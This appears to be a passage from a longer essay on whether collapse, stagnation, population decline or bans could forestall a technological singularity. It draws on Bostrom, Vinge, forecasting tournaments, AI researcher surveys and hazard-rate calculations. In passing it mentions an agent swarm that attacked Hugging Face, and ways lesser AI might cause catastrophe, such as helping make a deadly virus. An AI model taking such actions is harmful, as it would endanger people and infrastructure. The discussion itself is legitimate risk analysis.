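If civilisation recovers, a collapse may only delay a singularity. For example, if people would have built superintelligence in 2060, but a collapse in 2050 set them back by 300 years, their descendants could build it in 2360. They would still have to decide again whether to build it, and they might decide differently, especially if machines had caused the collapse.

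### Four families of futures

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) distinguishes four families of scenarios for humanity's future, though people sometimes argue as if the only possibilities were a singularity or a collapse that comes first.

| Family | What happens | Effect on a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out and leaves no successors | Rules out a later one |
| Recurrent collapse | Civilisation falls and recovers again and again | Keeps postponing it |
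| Plateau | Technology levels off, at today's level or somewhat above it | Prevents it |
| Posthumanity | Technology or wealth radically changes the human condition | May come about through one, or through slow growth |

Bostrom distinguishes local collapses, in which one society falls and others carry on, from a global collapse. Every collapse in history has been local, but nuclear weapons and global trade might make a global one possible. Still, he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that some people would survive but humanity could never recover from.

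He also thinks endless cycles are unlikely. Whatever caused them would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, however well prepared, without ever killing everyone. And if each cycle has some chance of ending the pattern, through extinction or a breakthrough, the pattern will almost certainly end eventually. With a 10% chance per cycle, the probability that it lasts 50 cycles is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

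Bostrom allows an exception if the chance of the cycles ending shrinks fast enough from one cycle to the next. If it starts at 10% and halves each time, the cycles have about an 81% chance of never ending. The chance might shrink like this if a civilisation used up more of the easily mined coal and oil on every attempt.

Besides singularity and collapse, a third possibility is a plateau, in which technology and the human condition stay near their present level. Bostrom doubts that technology will stop at today's level. If the world economy kept growing as it had in the half century before he wrote, it would be seven times as large by 2050 and almost fifty times as large by 2100. He also doubts that technology will stop permanently at a slightly higher level. Physics seems to allow far more than people have built, and difficult technologies would only take longer to develop, provided that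 engineers can divide the work into manageable steps. People could decide to stop, but the decision would have to bind every country and every underground laboratory for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it by means such as mind control might change the human condition so much that the result would no longer be a plateau.

We can conclude less about superintelligence from this argument than it seems. Bostrom's plateau lasts only if something blocks every route to a radically different human condition, including biotechnology and nanotechnology. But a world without superintelligence only requires AI to stall, or people to stop developing it. People who could control ageing might live for a thousand years, which would make them posthuman by Bostrom's standard, and still never build a machine more intelligent than themselves. On his timescale, a ban that broke down after 200 years would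 also be only a brief pause, even though it would outlast everyone now alive.

### Vinge's futures without a singularity

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes how the world might develop without a singularity, which Vinge had called inevitable fourteen years earlier. He supposed that programmers never learn to make good use of faster hardware. Large software projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then lose interest in better chips, manufacturers stop developing them even though physics would allow it, and nobody builds strong AI. Vinge called this the Age of Failed Dreams and imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking what had happened to the singularity.

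So far the opposite has happened. AI companies buy advanced chips in enormous numbers, and their models write a lot of software. But progress could still stall, and any of Vinge's three scenarios could follow.

- In *A Return to MADness*, environmental stress drives nations back to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War policy by which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. On one "bad afternoon" they fire their weapons. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of Vinge's talk, the survivors fall back to the Stone Age and gradually die out.
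- In *The Golden Age*, population falls peacefully to about 3 billion, education spreads, and everyone comes to enjoy a high standard of living. People stay youthful for centuries, which gives them a personal reason to care about the distant future.
- In *The Wheel of Time*, disasters and recoveries of various sizes follow one another, and people search the ruins for old software.

These scenarios roughly match Bostrom's extinction, plateau and recurrent collapse, although Vinge expected even the people of the Golden Age to become "something greater" in the end. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, but admitted that we know almost nothing about how far civilisation would fall in such cycles or how long recovery would take. The best protection he could suggest was self-sufficient settlements beyond the Earth. If one existed, a collapse of the whole Earth would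 be local in Bostrom's sense, and the settlers could continue research.

Vinge still regarded the singularity as the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. The foundation's summary drops the word "non-catastrophic", which makes him sound more confident than he was. Someone who gives catastrophe a 50% chance, a singularity 35% and everything else 15% would agree with what Vinge wrote without believing that a singularity is the most likely outcome overall.

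### Progress as a cause of collapse

Vinge left open the question of how close technology had come to "giving irritable individuals the power to kill us all". Bostrom generalises this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, but could not put it back if it did.

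Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if physics had not happened to make them hard to build. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered how to make a bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A ban on nuclear physics would have made other physicists curious, and some of them would have worked out the reason for it. No government could have confiscated every piece of glass, and a few people willing to use such bombs could have destroyed many cities.

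Stated exactly, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
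2. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation, particularly where national security is at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely, many are self-interested, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

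One objection is that people have been inventing things for thousands of years without destroying themselves, and many inventions, such as vaccines, have made them safer. Bostrom replies that we have been lucky rather than careful. A calculation with invented numbers shows why our survival so far may be weak evidence that we are safe. If people have made 1,000 inventions powerful enough to matter, and each had a 0.1% chance of being a black ball, they had a 37% chance of avoiding black balls altogether, so our survival would be unremarkable. At the same odds, there would be a 63% chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000.

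The record is even weaker evidence about inventions that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to observe a bad record. It is stronger evidence against devastation in Bostrom's sense, which most people would survive. Protective inventions help only if they arrive in time, and there may be no defence against some weapons. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, and the good record doesn't refute that.

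Even if the hypothesis is true, the devastation might not prevent a singularity. A world that had lost 15% of its people might still be able to make chips, or might regain that ability within a few decades. Efforts to prevent the devastation could be a greater obstacle to a singularity. Bostrom thinks that a general defence against black balls would require surveillance and global government on an unprecedented scale. Authorities powerful enough to stop one person with a home-made bomb could surely stop a laboratory full of specialized chips. Vinge's 1993 argument that someone else will always build what one country forbids would then no longer hold, and whoever ran that system would decide whether to build superintelligence.

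### Estimates of catastrophe

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would forecast.

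The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

Rose Hadshar and the institute break down the superforecasters' median estimates of catastrophe by cause. The superforecasters gave the pathogen figures in a different survey and estimated the total separately, so the rows needn't add up to it.

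| Cause of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.8% | 4% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.8% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.9% | 9% |

None of these figures is the probability of a collapse. A pandemic could kill 10% of humanity without damaging any factories, and research might resume within a few years. Vinge noted that even the Black Death made "barely a nick" in the long rise of population and technology. A war could wreck the industries that AI depends on while killing far fewer than 800 million people. Nuclear specialists later gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and superforecasters gave a median of 1%. Whether such a war destroyed advanced industry would depend on where it took place.

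There are two reasons not to rely heavily on the tournament's numbers. First, participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this makes more sense if people were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Second, the choice of experts may have raised their estimates. One commenter on the institute's announcement points out that 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays a great deal of attention to such risks.

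The wording of a question can also change the answers. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 1,000", their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. The effect was probably smaller among people used to working with probabilities, but nobody knows by how much.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers had become known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Both groups had overestimated progress in hydrogen production and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.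 Overall the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to their views of the long-term risks. So we can't judge from the results so far whether 9% or 20% is the better estimate of catastrophe, and either could be badly wrong.

### States that fell, and whether survivors could rebuild

The history of fallen societies is another kind of evidence. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) draws on a database of more than 440 societal lifespans over the last 5,000 years. Such work requires deciding what counts as a death. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources from a territory's people by force and impose rules on them, and it gives each state rough start and end dates.

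A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries, according to Washington State University. Some of the likely causes, such as environmental damage and growing inequality, still exist today. Kemp also argues that inequality makes societies fragile, according to the review *The People’s History of Collapse*.

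This is better evidence about governments than about technology. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its economy shrank badly, but its scientists, power stations and rockets remained. The end of a state can even benefit the people who paid its taxes, although historians have few accounts from them. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes that 99.99% of the people who lived in those millennia are missing from the record.

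Some collapses did destroy important skills. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, people in Greece stopped writing for about four centuries. They began again by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people of the eastern Mediterranean. Such recoveries are encouraging, but the Greeks had neighbours who had kept the skill. A global collapse would leave no such neighbours, and historians have no example of a recovery from such a collapse.

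In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez considered whether a collapse would lead to extinction within decades. Her cases included the deaths of 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the population, the last of which would leave about 800,000 people. She thought extinction very unlikely, because survivors would be spread over many places and could live for a time on stored food and goods while they relearned how to farm.

Rebuilding industry would take much longer than surviving. People could salvage refined metal from the ruins, and they would know from books and the ruins themselves what was possible. But earlier generations have already burned much of the coal and oil near the surface. Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, as it does for some Brazilian producers, but it takes a lot of forest. A second industrial revolution could be slower than the first because fuel would be harder to extract, or faster because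 people would know what they were aiming at, and nobody has good grounds for saying which. Either way, Bostrom's judgement that survivors could eventually rebuild looks reasonable, though it is untested.

### Decline without a disaster

Invention could also stop while everyone lived in peace and comfort. The economist Charles Jones describes how in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In his model, people produce the new ideas that raise living standards, so fewer people produce fewer ideas. If families stay small, the population keeps shrinking, and people will only ever have a finite number of ideas.

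In the simplest version, the stock of ideas, A, grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. If ideas now grow at a rate g per year and the population shrinks at a rate η, the growth rate of ideas falls at the rate η as well. Adding up all future growth gives

ln(A_final / A_today) = g/η.

Suppose the stock of ideas is growing by 2% a year and the population is shrinking by 1%. The right-hand side is then 2, so the stock of ideas never exceeds e², or about 7.4, times its present size. A century of steady 2% growth would bring the same increase.

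Ideas may also become harder to find, as Thorstad argued. Jones represents this with a number β, which measures how quickly research becomes more difficult as knowledge accumulates. If the output of research is proportional to the number of people, the limit becomes

A_final / A_today = (1 + βg/η)^(1/β).

With β = 3, roughly the value that Jones and his colleagues found for the American economy as a whole, the stock of ideas grows in total by a factor of only 7^(1/3), or 1.9. At today's rate, it would grow that much in 32 years.

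With these figures, people alone will never reach superintelligence if it is more than 32 years' worth of progress away. Chalmers allowed up to three centuries for emulating a brain together with its body and surroundings. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, even the more generous version of the model allows only a third of that much progress. The comparison is rough, because "ideas" here means whatever makes the whole economy more productive, and a society can concentrate on AI and make much faster progress there. But it shows how a civilisation could stop short of a singularity without a war, a ban or any physical limit.

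A yearly fall of 1% is realistic for a society with small families. Women need to have about 2.1 children on average to keep the population steady. If they have 1.5, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, which is a fall of about 1.1% a year over a 30-year generation. But the United Nations projects that the world's population won't peak until the 2080s, and the number of researchers can grow for longer as more people in poorer countries go to university.

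The limit also depends on the population shrinking forever. If it fell to 3 billion and stayed there, as in Vinge's Golden Age, people would keep having new ideas without limit, though more slowly than a larger population would. Projecting today's birth rates centuries ahead would repeat the mistake people made with von Foerster's curve.

In Robin Hanson's version, set out on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, civilisation eventually recovers. He thinks innovation depends on the size of the whole economy, so he expects it to nearly stop, perhaps for centuries, once population and output fall. Meanwhile, groups that keep having large families, such as the Amish in North America and the most strictly observant Orthodox Jews, would grow until they made up most of humanity. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate, they would number 8 billion in a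 little under 300 years.

That figure is an extrapolation, and young people might leave such groups in greater numbers as the groups grew. But if Hanson is right, declining population would delay a singularity for centuries rather than prevent it. The people who could then build superintelligence might not want to, since the Amish have kept their large families partly by being selective about technology.

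In Jones's model, it doesn't matter whether people or machines have the ideas, and he recognizes that automated research could keep growth going as the population falls. A shrinking population therefore prevents a singularity only if AI stalls before it can do most of the work of human researchers. If AI reaches that point in the next few decades, the population decline will come too late to prevent one.

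### A collapse caused by lesser AI

AI could cause a collapse before any machine became superintelligent. Hadshar lists ways that participants in the tournament thought AI might cause a catastrophe, including biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. Some of these don't require an AI to have its own aims. A system that showed a small group how to make a deadly virus would create the kind of vulnerability that Bostrom illustrates with nuclear weapons that are easy to make. A swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might also spread through the computers that run banks, ports and power grids.

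Sceptics in the tournament replied that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that AI might improve security as well as weaken it. The fact that people in remote places might survive is a good reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction, but they don't run chip factories, so their survival is a poor reason to doubt a collapse.

Informed people disagree widely in their forecasts. Superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, while AI experts gave 12%. These questions didn't separate superintelligence from lesser systems. A survey after the tournament came closer by asking about extinction if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. It defined this mainly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, which could still fall well short of superintelligence. Among those who answered, the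 superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% on this assumption, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

This kind of collapse differs from an ordinary war or pandemic because the same progress that brings a singularity closer also makes the collapse more likely. Treating the two probabilities as independent will therefore give the wrong answer.

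A collapse caused by AI would also tend to stop the AI soon afterwards, because today's systems depend on people to mine the materials, make the chips and keep the power on. But if machines could run mines, power stations and chip factories by themselves, they could go on designing their successors after human civilisation collapsed, and the collapse wouldn't prevent a singularity.

A disaster smaller than collapse might do more to prevent a singularity. If an AI system killed a million people but left industry intact, governments would still be able to enforce a ban and would have a much stronger reason to agree on one. Survivors of a collapse might be just as determined, but they could not enforce a ban on whoever rebuilt the chip factories centuries later.

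## What forecasts of a singularity are conditional on

Many people who publish forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive assume that no war, ban, collapse or similar event will stop it. This is a legitimate way to forecast, as long as anyone who quotes the result also states the condition. Most of these forecasts are also for something short of a singularity, such as AI that can do people's jobs.

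### The clause in the surveys

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked the experts by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They also told them to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". On that assumption, the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

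The clause is ambiguous about what it rules out. A nuclear war would clearly count as a major disruption. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would disrupt AI research but leave most of science alone, so one respondent might ignore a ban while another allowed for it. The two could then give different dates even if they agreed about everything else. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had used a narrower condition in 2011, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". A ban isn't a catastrophe, so people who answered that question should have taken bans into account.

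Müller and Bostrom also left answers of "never" out of the averages behind these dates. Seven respondents said the probability of the machines arriving would never reach 50%, and 28 said it would never reach 90%. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median answer for 90% moves to about the 60th percentile of the years named, which is probably some way past 2075.

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, adopted the same wording. The combined forecast in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was 36.6 years until high-level machine intelligence, provided that science continued without major negative disruption. According to the AI Impacts wiki, respondents to one version of the question give the year by which a milestone will be "feasible" with a given probability. A forecast of feasibility could still be correct if researchers learned how to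 build such machines and governments then forbade them to. So these dates leave out disasters and much of what Chalmers calls motivational defeaters.

It makes sense to ask the question this way because AI researchers know about AI research, but most of them have no special knowledge of nuclear strategy or international law. Assuming that nothing interferes lets them answer the part they know about. Anyone who uses their answer as a forecast of what will happen first has to account for the chance that something does interfere.

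### What the latest forecasts predict

In September 2026 AI Impacts published its fourth survey, introduced on its page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The new survey belongs to the same series, so its date presumably depends on the same assumption about science.

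AI Impacts defines the machines more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. But when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The gap is odd because machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why it is so large. Since the answer changed this much with the wording, it would be a mistake to treat either year as precise.

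Only 10% of those invited replied to the survey. It probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because researchers there now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. They may know more about recent progress or be more inclined to believe in it.

Neither 2042 nor 2098 is a date for a singularity. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher thought an argument for an intelligence explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence was 60%. Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question and got medians of 75% within 30 years and 10% within two years. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 50% and 5%. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report on progress beyond human-level AI, leaves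 open whether AI will soon plateau near human intelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and the superforecasters' median date, under the same condition, is 2047.

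The institute set a high standard for this intelligence. It must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI research is one of those occupations, so a system that met this standard might be able to start an intelligence explosion. The system must also be on sale, so a company that kept one to itself and used it to design better ones could cause a singularity before the panel had grounds to agree that the standard had been met.

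The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In August the group estimated that real-world progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

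The group's favourite method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimates that AI doubles programmers' speed, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires programmers to work 20 times as fast as they would without AI. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. If AI currently makes programmers only 4% faster, which he regards as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation puts the milestone in the spring of 2030. His colleague Brendan Halstead thinks the group's model is too confident, so he gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

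All of these forecasts are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", which means, for example, that governments don't step in to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project admits it was previously unclear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that it adjusted for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. It now uses the condition throughout because it thinks forecasting what is technically feasible is more informative than guessing how much people will slow down.

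The condition can make a large difference. In the same group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation and not a prediction, so it isn't evidence of how likely a delay is, but the group does think governments could plausibly push back the date it otherwise expects by ten years. The condition has already not fully held, since OpenAI paused training in 2026 and Anthropic delayed it.

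The Automated Coder, a milestone in programming, would not itself be a singularity. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats superintelligence as a separate, later event and defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecast dates for the Automated Coder change often. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

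In November the group published another update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) with the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This is a forecast of something close to a singularity. If the group kept to the rule it had adopted in August, the forecast is conditional on nobody slowing AI development, although the word "will" makes it sound unconditional.

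In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi disputes the 2027 date for AI that can fully automate AI research, putting the chance at somewhat under 50%. He adds that all such dates move later if companies or governments act together. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and is calling for a pause. A pause might prevent that progress, but this wouldn't show that Christiano had misjudged the technology, because nobody can fairly judge a conditional forecast once its condition has failed.

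### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

The panel's condition is easy to remove, because the panel also estimated how likely the condition is. If there is an 80% chance of general AI before 2100, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes before 2100, the chance that it comes by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

The experts also gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, on the same condition. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives 20% and 60%. The overall probability therefore passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, at around 2057 if it rises steadily between those years. Read as one person's view, the panel's figures imply that general AI is more likely to arrive after 2050 or not at all than by 2050, though someone who reads that the experts' median date is 2050 may think they expect it by then.

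But the panel's figures are medians of different people's answers, and multiplying medians can give a badly wrong result. Suppose three forecasters give general AI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 90% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each forecaster's own two figures gives 19%, 72% and 20% for 2050, and the median of those is 20%. The 40% for the real panel is a reasonable reading of its figures, but the panel's median answer to a direct question might have been quite different.

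The probability of a singularity also depends on whether general AI leads to machines vastly better than humans. For illustration, we can borrow the 60% chance from AI Impacts' 2022 survey that such machines follow within 30 years of general AI. If general AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. The full chance of such machines by 2080 is higher, because general AI that arrived in 2055 could also lead to them by then.

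The surveys' condition is harder to remove. Respondents assume that science continues undisturbed but don't estimate how likely that is. Suppose a major disruption has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, regardless of progress in AI. The chance of one between AI Impacts' latest survey and 2042 is then about 5%. Multiplying the survey's 50% by the 95% chance of no disruption gives about 47%. This is slightly too low because it leaves out cases where people build the machines before the disruption happens, for example if they build them in 2035 and the disruption comes in 2041.

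### Which comes first

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose, for illustration, that a singularity has a hazard rate of 3% and a permanent collapse has one of 0.3%, and that whichever comes first rules out the other. In any year before either happens, a singularity is ten times as likely as a collapse. So if one of them eventually happens, the chance that it is a singularity is 10 in 11, or about 91%.

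Working out the chance within a given period takes slightly more mathematics. Call the two rates s and c, and suppose that both events can happen at any moment. The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(s + c)t). For a singularity to come first, and to come during the next short interval dt, neither event must have happened before and a singularity must happen then. The chance of this is

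s e^(−(s + c)t) dt.

Adding up these chances from now until T years from now gives

P(singularity within T years and before a collapse) = s/(s + c) × (1 − e^(−(s + c)T)).

The second factor is the chance that one of the two events happens within T years, and the first is the share of those cases in which that event is a singularity. With no risk of collapse, c is 0 and the formula becomes 1 − e^(−sT).

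| Period | s = 3%, no collapse | s = 3%, c = 0.3% | s = 0.3%, no collapse | s = 0.3%, c = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 78% | 73% | 14% | 13% |
| 500 years | almost 100% | 91% | 78% | 48% |
| Ever | 100% | 91% | 100% | 50% |

Over 50 years, a 0.3% annual risk of collapse makes little difference because it has little time to accumulate. It lowers the probability of a singularity from 78% to 73% when one is likely soon, and from 14% to 13% when it isn't. Over an unlimited period, the probability depends only on the ratio of the annual rates of singularity and collapse. If both rates are 0.3%, the probability of a singularity is 50%, whereas without the risk of collapse it would eventually be certain.

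A person who expects a singularity within a few decades can therefore nearly ignore collapse when estimating the singularity's probability, but someone who claims that it is bound to come, even if it takes a thousand years, can't. The further away a singularity is, the smaller the yearly chance of a permanent collapse has to be for that claim to hold.

A rate of 0.3% a year is probably too high for a permanent collapse. The experts in the tournament described earlier gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, or almost 0.3% a year, and civilisation would recover from most such catastrophes. If the rate for a permanent collapse is 0.03% a year, a singularity with a rate of 0.3% a year again comes first 91% of the time.

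The same formula works for anything else that would permanently rule out a singularity. If people had a 1% chance each year of reaching a permanent agreement to prevent one, the combined annual rate of events that rule it out would be 1.3%, and the chance of a singularity coming first would fall from 91% to 3/4.3, or 70%. Few agreements are permanent, and a temporary one only delays the event. Unlike a collapse, it lowers the chance of a singularity by a given date more than the chance that one ever happens. Suppose governments hold the annual chance of a singularity at zero for ten years, the length of the delay in *Plan A*, and it then returns to 3%, while the risk of collapse continues throughout. The chance of a singularity within 50 years falls from 73% to 65%, but the chance that it ever happens falls only from 91% to 88%.

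### When "sooner or later" fails without a collapse

The 100% in the table's bottom row depends on rates that never change. The earlier example of a yearly chance that halves is one case of a general rule. If nothing else can rule out a singularity, the chance that one ever happens is

1 − e^(−H),

where H is the total of the rate over all future time. If the rate stays at 3%, H is infinite and the event is certain. If it starts at 3% and declines by 5% a year, H is 0.03/0.05, or 0.6, and the chance that a singularity ever happens is only 45%.

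A declining rate doesn't always give a finite total. Suppose the rate after t years is 0.3/(10 + t), which also starts at 3%. The total grows without limit, though very slowly, so a singularity is eventually certain. Its probability reaches 50% after about 91 years, 90% after about 21,500 years and 99% after about 46 million years. Certainty on that timescale isn't of much use, and over so long a period almost any risk of permanent collapse would remove it.

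If the annual rates for a singularity and a collapse both decline, neither may ever happen. If the rates start at 3% for a singularity and 0.3% for a collapse, and both fall by 5% a year, a singularity comes first in 44% of cases and a collapse in 4%. In the other 52%, civilisation continues indefinitely without either, which is the plateau that Bostrom thought unlikely.

The rate might decline because researchers have already tried the most promising methods, because a ban has become an established part of international law, or because a shrinking population has fewer ideas, as in Jones's model. It can also decline just because we learn from waiting. Suppose we think there is an 80% chance that superintelligence is possible, in which case a singularity has a rate of 3% a year, and a 20% chance that it is impossible. Our estimate of the rate starts at 2.4%. If a century passes without a singularity,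 we should lower the chance that superintelligence is possible to about 17%, and our estimate of the rate falls to 0.5%. As of today, the chance that a singularity ever happens can't exceed 80%.

The expert panel's forecast has a similar shape. Its figures imply a yearly rate for general AI of about 1.7% until 2039, 2.6% until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2.0% for the rest of the century. We would expect the fall after 2065 from people who think something may be preventing general AI if it hasn't arrived by then. The panel's remaining 20% covers both "after 2100" and "never", so we can't infer from its forecast whether general AI is certain eventually.

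### When the same progress drives both risks

The calculations so far treat the rate of collapse as independent of AI. If more capable AI makes both a singularity and a collapse more likely, the two rates will tend to rise and fall together.

If the two rates stay in proportion, changing them affects the timing but not the odds of which event comes first. For example, a singularity that is always ten times as likely as a collapse comes first in 91% of the cases in which either happens, even if both rates double one year and halve the next.

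The correlation matters more when we try to remove a forecast's condition. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, there is a 30% chance of a permanent collapse this century before any singularity, and an 80% chance of a singularity if no collapse comes first. If progress is slow, these chances are 2% and 20%. The overall chance of a singularity this century is then

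0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.378, or about 38%.

Now the forecaster answers a survey question that assumes no collapse happens. She can interpret this assumption in two ways. If she treats the absence of a collapse as something she has observed, it is a sign that progress was probably slow, and her answer is 45%. If she imagines that somebody prevents every collapse, fast and slow progress remain equally likely, and her answer is 50%. A reader of the survey can't tell which interpretation she used.

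The overall chance of avoiding a collapse is 84%. Multiplying this by 45% gives the correct chance of a singularity, 38%, but multiplying it by 50% gives 42%. That is too high because collapses mostly happen when progress is fast, which is also when a singularity is most likely. If AI instead protected people, for example by helping them stop pandemics, collapses would mostly happen when progress was slow. Swapping the two collapse probabilities would raise the chance of a singularity to 46%, so 42% would be too low.

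Estimates of the danger from AI don't supply the missing rate of collapse. In AI Impacts' new survey, according to Portfolio, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. But much of that danger may come from superintelligence itself, and a disaster that follows a singularity doesn't make the singularity less likely.

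Faster progress can make a singularity less likely in the long run if it raises the risk of collapse by a larger factor than it raises the chance of a singularity. Suppose that rapid development gives a singularity an annual rate of 3% and a collapse an annual rate of 1.5%, while slower development gives them rates of 1% and 0.3%. Rapid development then makes a singularity more likely within 50 years (60% compared with 37%) but less likely ever to happen (67% compared with 77%).

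## The expected-value case for acting on a low probability

The probability of a singularity can be a few per cent or close to 100 per cent, depending on the assumptions. Chalmers thinks we needn't settle the figure before acting. An intelligence explosion might cure all known diseases and end poverty, or it might end the human race. With so much at stake, he writes, "even a small chance" of a singularity is a reason to work out what forms it might take and whether we can influence the result.

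In his later reply to commentators, Chalmers said that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. He didn't calculate that number, and it is small, about as many people as a large secondary school employs.

### Whether other problems matter more

Chalmers was answering two critics who thought the subject was a distraction. McDermott thought it was more important to discuss environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. In *The Mystery of David Chalmers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2012) was more worried about our dependence on the internet. In a passage that the website AirVectors quotes, he calls thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime" and asks how many governments and companies have a plan for carrying on if the internet crashes.

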